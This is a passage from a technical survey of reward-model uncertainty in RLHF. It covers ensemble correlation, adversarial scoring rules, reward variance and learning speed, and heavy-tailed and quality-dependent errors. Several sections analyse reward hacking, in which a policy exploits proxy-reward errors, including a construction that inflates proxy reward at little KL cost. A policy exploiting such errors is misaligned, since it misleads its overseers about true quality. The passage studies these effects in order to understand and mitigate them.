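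If true rewards and errors are normally distributed and the true rewards have variance 1, best-of-100 selection using a single member gives an average true reward of 1.67. Using the mean of five members raises this to 1.75. If the entire error variance of 1.25 were independent between members, the mean of five would give 2.24.

Calibration can hide this problem. Multiplying the ensemble's mean score by $1/2.05\approx0.49$ gives the correct posterior mean, so the scores become calibrated as predictions of the true reward. This changes neither their order nor the average true reward of 1.75. A calibrated ensemble can therefore still have almost all of its shared error, which may partly explain why Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated but poor at identifying their own mistakes.

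If the errors of $k$ members have correlation $\rho$, averaging them works as well as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example $\rho$ is 0.8, so five members are worth about 1.2. Afrin and Shihab's estimate that four judges were worth 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, even though those judges came from three model families.

Disagreement could still be useful if shared and individual errors grew together on unfamiliar responses. For example, if the total error variance were always about four times the variance between members, a larger penalty would correct for the difference. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that every member extrapolated in the same direction, such as too high a reward for overlong summaries. One could test whether shared error is the main obstacle by collecting responses selected for high reward and comparing the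 ensemble's disagreement with its actual error on each. If disagreement reliably identified the largest errors, something else would have to be the main obstacle.

Laplace approximations and Gaussian processes don't depend on disagreement between separately trained models, but they have a similar limit. Their variance measures uncertainty that more labels would reduce. If the judges overrate long answers, more labels reduce the variance without correcting that bias.

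### One formula for the three scoring rules

Mean, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring look like unrelated ways of handling disagreement. Hahami and colleagues derive all three by imagining an opponent. The reward model gives each response a distribution of possible rewards $p(r)$. The opponent may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

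$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The opponent's best choice is $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since $\log(Q^*/p)=-r/\beta-\log C$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,p)=-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log C.$$

Putting this back into the first formula cancels the two reward terms and leaves

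$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. As $\beta$ grows, every term after the first vanishes and the mean remains. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst case, which for an ensemble is the lowest score. If $p$ is normal, the series stops after the second term, which gives variance-penalised scoring with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

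For the two responses from the earlier example, the formula gives:

| β | A: exact formula | A: mean and variance only | B: exact formula | B: mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.44 | −5.50 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | −0.58 | −68.50 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

Four of the five models score A favourably and one scores it at −0.6, so A's scores are far from normally distributed. At small $\beta$, the variance-penalised version scores A far below −0.6, the lowest score any member gave it.

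Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the opponent and for the policy's KL penalty, which they describe as a simplification. A strong KL penalty then brings the effective reward close to the mean. The plain minimum doesn't change with $\beta$, but it also leads to nearly the same policy when $\beta$ is large, because the policy depends on $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and so none of the three rules moves it far. At $\beta=10$, mean scoring multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.03 and worst-case scoring multiplies them by 0.84. At $\beta=0.1$, the factors are 20 and 0.00000004.

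The paper contains no experiments. Its formula predicts that the best $\lambda$ halves when $\beta$ doubles, and a sweep over both settings would test this. Existing settings don't follow the formula. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in one of their PPO comparisons, while the formula gives $\lambda=50$ for their successful KL penalty of 0.01. This mismatch casts doubt on using the same $\beta$ for the opponent and the policy, but it doesn't refute the derivation, since the two could have different values.

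A large $\lambda$ also magnifies errors in the variance estimate. If $s^2$ is the variance estimated from $k$ normally distributed scores with true variance $\sigma^2$, then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The relative standard error of $s^2$ is therefore $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is the 71% mentioned earlier for five members. With five members, about 6% of responses also have an estimated variance less than a fifth of the true one. Best-of-$n$ with a variance penalty favours these responses because it penalizes them too little, so the optimizer's curse applies to the penalty as well.

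#### Whether variance should count at all

If the posterior is correct, a policy's expected true reward is the average of the posterior means. If the aim is to maximize that expected reward, variance is irrelevant to the final choice, and penalizing it can only make the choice worse. A penalty makes sense if one distrusts the posterior or especially wants to avoid bad outcomes. The opponent in Hahami and colleagues' paper represents that distrust. The paper also derives a mirror-image formula, without an opponent, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward.

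A better-calibrated variance therefore helps a penalty only when the mean is wrong and the variance indicates where. To test this, one could give a reward model accurate posterior means on the policy's own responses, then add a variance penalty. If the average gold reward still rose, this account would be incomplete.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how much scores vary between the responses the policy is likely to write. Reward variance differs from the variance in a reward estimate, which concerns a single response.

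Policy gradient methods learn from differences in reward between sampled responses. If every sample earns the same reward, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes, the gradient contains no information about which was better. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the gold and proxy rewards, however accurate the reward model is. Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) shows that the expected improvement from a basic policy gradient step is at least proportional to the reward variance.

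A short calculation shows how variance and accuracy combine. If the KL penalty is strong, the best policy for a proxy reward $r$ changes the expected true reward $R$ by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,R)}{\beta}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_R}{\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_R$ are their standard deviations over the starting policy's responses. The gain in the proxy reward itself is $\sigma_r^2/\beta$. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found a relationship of this kind in experiments, where the reward gained over supervised fine-tuning tracked the reward variance divided by a regularisation constant.

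Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, all labelled by a gold model. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
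|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative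 correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

High variance doesn't compensate for inaccurate rewards. In a further test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance increased the proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly. Longer training also changes the comparison, because the gold reward levels off sooner with a learned reward model and may then fall.

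These results apply to policies that learn from their own samples. Best-of-$n$ doesn't need reward variance, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Some offline control algorithms did well even with a constant reward, which has no variance.

Calibration could make learning slower. If a reward model's uncertainty is high for most of the responses a policy is likely to write, a correct posterior mean pulls their scores towards the same prior value and leaves little difference between them. Razin and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so this is only a prediction. One could test the broader claim that low reward variance slows learning by comparing reward models with the same scale and accuracy on the policy's responses but different variances. If they raised the gold reward equally fast, reward variance wouldn't explain why a policy can learn slowly from an accurate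 reward model. Razin and colleagues also suggest that combining several reward models may lower the risk of very low reward variance. Ensembles would then have a benefit unrelated to uncertainty estimates.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may give no protection when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward of these policies may be no better than the starting policy's.

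The proof takes the rare responses that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $1/t$. This adds at least about one point to the average score, whatever the threshold. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those responses were:

| Chance of a score above t | KL cost at t = 100 | KL cost at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ | 0.08 nats | 0.01 nats |
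| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | 0.94 nats | 0.99 nats |
| Standard normal | 50 nats | 500 nats |

With the power law, more extreme responses are cheaper to exploit. With the normal distribution they quickly become unaffordable.

Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 10 points and a lead of 100 points both mean a preference probability above 99.99%, so ECE on preferences would hardly differ between them. But at $\beta=1$, the best policy gives a response with the 100-point lead $e^{90}$ times as much extra weight as one with the 10-point lead. Two reward models can therefore have almost the same ECE and lead to very different policies.

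Best-of-$n$ is less exposed because it uses only ranks, but heavy-tailed errors can make it useless at large $n$. Gui and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and errors don't depend on quality, the true reward can keep improving with $n$ when errors are normal. It plateaus when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score eventually gives no information about quality, and the true reward returns to that of a random response.

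Current reward models don't seem to be heavy-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores consistent with light tails, although one model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Because ordinary reward models don't seem heavy-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made their rewards heavy-tailed on purpose. To rule out heavy tails as the cause of a particular failure, one could plot how quickly high scores become rarer among the bad responses that the policy writes late in training.

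If heavy tails do appear, changing the penalty may help more than improving calibration. Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a few responses much more likely more heavily. At order 2, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $r-t$ when the reward $r$ is above some threshold $t$, and gives it zero probability otherwise. With $t=0$, the factor for a reward of 2.5 is 1.25 times the factor for a reward of 2, compared with 148 times under a KL penalty with coefficient 0.1. The gold reward was much steadier in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward also prevents this failure, though real differences beyond the bound would then have no effect on the policy.

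#### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails alone don't guarantee good results. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because a response's error is related to its quality. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores all come from mediocre responses with large errors, so the expected quality of the selected response falls back to the average.

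Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this starts to matter. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^*$ samples, where

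$$\log n^*=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the means differ by one point and $\sigma_c=1$, this happens at about 3,000 samples when $\sigma_w=1.25$, but at about seven when $\sigma_w=1.5$. Whether best-of-100 helps or does harm can therefore depend on a modest difference in spread.

An increasing recalibration can't fix this, because it keeps answers in the same order, while the correct posterior mean falls at the highest scores. An uncertainty estimate could, if it is higher for wrong answers with inflated scores than for correct answers with the same score. A variance penalty would work best in this case, which is easy to check on problems with known answers. If the estimate were no higher for those wrong answers, the penalty couldn't favor the correct ones, even if the estimate were perfectly calibrated on average.
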